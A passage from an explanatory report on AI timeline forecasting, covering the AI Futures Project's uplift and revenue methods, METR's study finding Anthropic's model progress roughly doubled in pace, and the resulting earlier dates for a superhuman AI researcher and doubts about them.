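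This model put fully automated coding about three to five years later than the old one did. The change came more from better modeling than from new evidence. In particular, the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up AI research before it could fully automate coding. The evidence that overturned the group's forecasts in November 2026 concerned this same assumption.

The forecasters accounted for continual learning mainly through judgment. The AI Futures Project listed it among the possible missing ingredients that forecasters have to weigh for themselves, and its members adjust their forecasting model's output to reach their final dates. Kokotajlo was unimpressed by most arguments that current methods have reached a limit, but he found two limitations especially plausible: the lack of continual learning and the large amount of data that models need. He thought there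 had been some progress on both but was unsure how much. If agents can't automate research without learning on the job, the dates would move later, but nobody can say by how many years.

### Uplift, revenue and time to train

By August 2026, the group had lost some confidence in using time horizons to predict when an AC would arrive. Nobody knew how long a horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed about how sharply the trend should bend upward. The group therefore added two other methods, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue.

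Coding uplift, u, is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. A value of 1 means no help, so the simple version of the method assumes that u − 1 grows exponentially:

u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is today's uplift and d is the time in which u − 1 doubles. The time until uplift reaches the level of an AC, u_AC, is then

t = d × log₂[(u_AC − 1) / (u₀ − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2 and a doubling time of 5 months, with the AC arriving at an uplift of 20. These estimates give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which puts the AC in May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months would put it in November 2027.

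None of these inputs is well known. In surveys, Anthropic's staff reported that their coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so u − 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Correcting for an unusually strong model, Mythos Preview, lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. But staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's study had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

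For the revenue method, the group compared the leading developer's revenue with its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points. The forecaster then has to guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an AC, which is no easier than guessing the right time horizon. Kokotajlo found it striking that the three methods gave him nearly the same date. He had chosen the inputs before anyone calculated the results, but his guesses for the three methods weren't fully independent because one person made them all.

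The August version also began counting the time a company needs to retrain its models with new algorithms. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the group had previously left this time out, so in effect each discovery improved the AI at once. That is even more continuous than the daily updates OpenBrain makes in the scenario. The new version simulates the training run of the leading model, and takeoffs became somewhat slower, with less chance of a very fast one.

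In the scenario, continuous training could let a company use its discoveries sooner. Suppose researchers find an improvement every week, and each new model takes two months to train. On average, the model doing the research lacks the latest month or more of discoveries. If the company can add each improvement to a running model, it loses much less time. Some improvements, such as a new architecture, would still need a new run.

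The group graded the scenario again in August, just after publishing another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Events now seemed to be moving at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. Part of the apparent improvement may come from the group dropping older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had done very badly. The group considered the early 2026 entry, about coding automation, very accurate. The mid-2026 entry did worse because China hadn't combined its leading AI projects as the scenario describes.

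### METR's study of Anthropic

METR wrote the report that changed the forecasts in November. Some of its staff spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, until late October 2026, together working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

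METR also saw figures on pretraining, RL and the computing used for each. Records like these could show whether Anthropic keeps a single RL run going for months. But Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it redacted most of the key evidence. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own conclusions depended on the missing material. It added that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so seeing it wouldn't necessarily settle the matter. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

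METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

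Other ways of analyzing the same scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR said the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%, though other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

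Figures that Anthropic published a month later also suggest acceleration, and that it had not ended in October. Its strongest internal models gained 10.5 points between August and November 2026, while its Sonnet models had taken eight months, from June 2024 to February 2025, to gain the same amount. Two such short periods can't establish a trend, and the November model came too late for METR's study.

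The result also matters for Anthropic's safety rules, which define a threshold of "dramatically accelerated" progress. The company reaches it when its models improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, and when AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it might reach the threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public report that Anthropic already had. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and didn't see the redacted evidence. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

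### Why the forecasters were surprised

To isolate AI's share of the acceleration, Lifland and colleagues took 80% of the increase in speed. Progress 1.9 times as fast as before is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so they used a figure of about 1.7 times for the speedup from AI alone. *AI 2027* places the same speedup in overall progress about five months later, in the spring of 2027. This is what the group meant by being five months ahead of the scenario. The comparison covers only AI's effect on the pace of research, and other developments could still be behind the scenario.

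The comparison is easy to misread, because *AI 2027* also has an uplift of 1.9 by the end of 2026, which looks higher than 1.7. But the 1.9 is for software progress, while the 1.7 is for all progress, including the part that comes from more computing. Cotra explains the difference in steps. If software and computing normally contribute equally, and computing keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to triple before overall progress doubles:

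(1 + 3) / 2 = 2

If software normally contributes two thirds, software progress must be 2.5 times as fast. By the same calculation, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires software progress to be about 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast, which is more than 1.9.

Researchers' own work has to speed up more than software progress does, because they also need computing to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labor, so tripling progress without extra computing for experiments takes nine times as much labor. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers were working as if everything they did went ten times faster. Staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

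The same steps help to explain why the group's August forecasts had made an overall speed-up of 1.7 so unlikely. Kokotajlo had estimated a coding uplift of 2, with the excess above 1 doubling every five months, which gives an uplift of about 2.5 by November. Even if all research work sped up by that much, software progress would be only about 1.6 times as fast, and overall progress about 1.3 times. An overall speed-up of 1.7 would need nearly six times the labor. The AI Futures Model, which is far more complex than this calculation, gave a similar result. Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, gave a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 in November 2026.

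The group then tried several ways of estimating when an SAR would arrive.

| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic keeps automating research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
| Each capability point adds ever more software uplift | July or December 2027 |
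| A simple model of self-improvement by the researcher Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods use data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The last method also relies on simulations that were very unusual in Kokotajlo's version of the model. To get the February date, the group discarded every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate, and fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's had reached that speed-up. The date moved later when the group also required the simulations to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. A model that gave such a low probability to what happened may well be wrong in ways that this kind of filtering can't fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and reached no firm conclusion.

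They nevertheless recommended that the whole industry pause and that governments then negotiate an international agreement. They thought that an SAR in 2027 would arrive before companies knew how to align it, and that China could probably steal the methods used to train it. Anthropic announced its six-week delay 20 days after the recommendation, but the group estimates that the delay changes the dates by only a few days.

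### Doubts about the acceleration

The lower of METR's figures gives a much smaller speed-up. It covers models from all developers, and on that measure progress was 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is short for recursive self-improvement) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so on this reading the November report would hardly have been a surprise.

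Mowshowitz concedes that the scores of public models alone can also be read as a single jump when Mythos appeared, with the same pace of improvement before and after. He had never found this reading convincing, and he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule it out. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. But outsiders can't test unreleased models, so they have to trust Anthropic's measurements and METR's check of them.

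Mowshowitz was more puzzled that the report had surprised so many people. In September, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, and people inside the leading companies had been warning of short timelines for months. In April, the AI Futures Project had mentioned such claims as evidence that deserved some weight, but not much.

A more basic doubt is whether progress on well-specified tasks carries over to research, where success is often slow to confirm or hard to define. Ten days after the forecasts changed, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models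 did worse on tasks that need judgment. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor wasn't surprised by the weak results on open-ended tasks and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

These results are some evidence against the earliest date in the group's table. In the simulations behind the February 2027 forecast, AI typically had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, and designing a useful evaluation requires such taste. But Anthropic's internal models are stronger than the public ones that METR tested, and one kind of task is a narrow basis for judging research taste. In August, Halstead cited contrary preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched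 expert humans at research taste, though the tasks had answers that the researchers could check.
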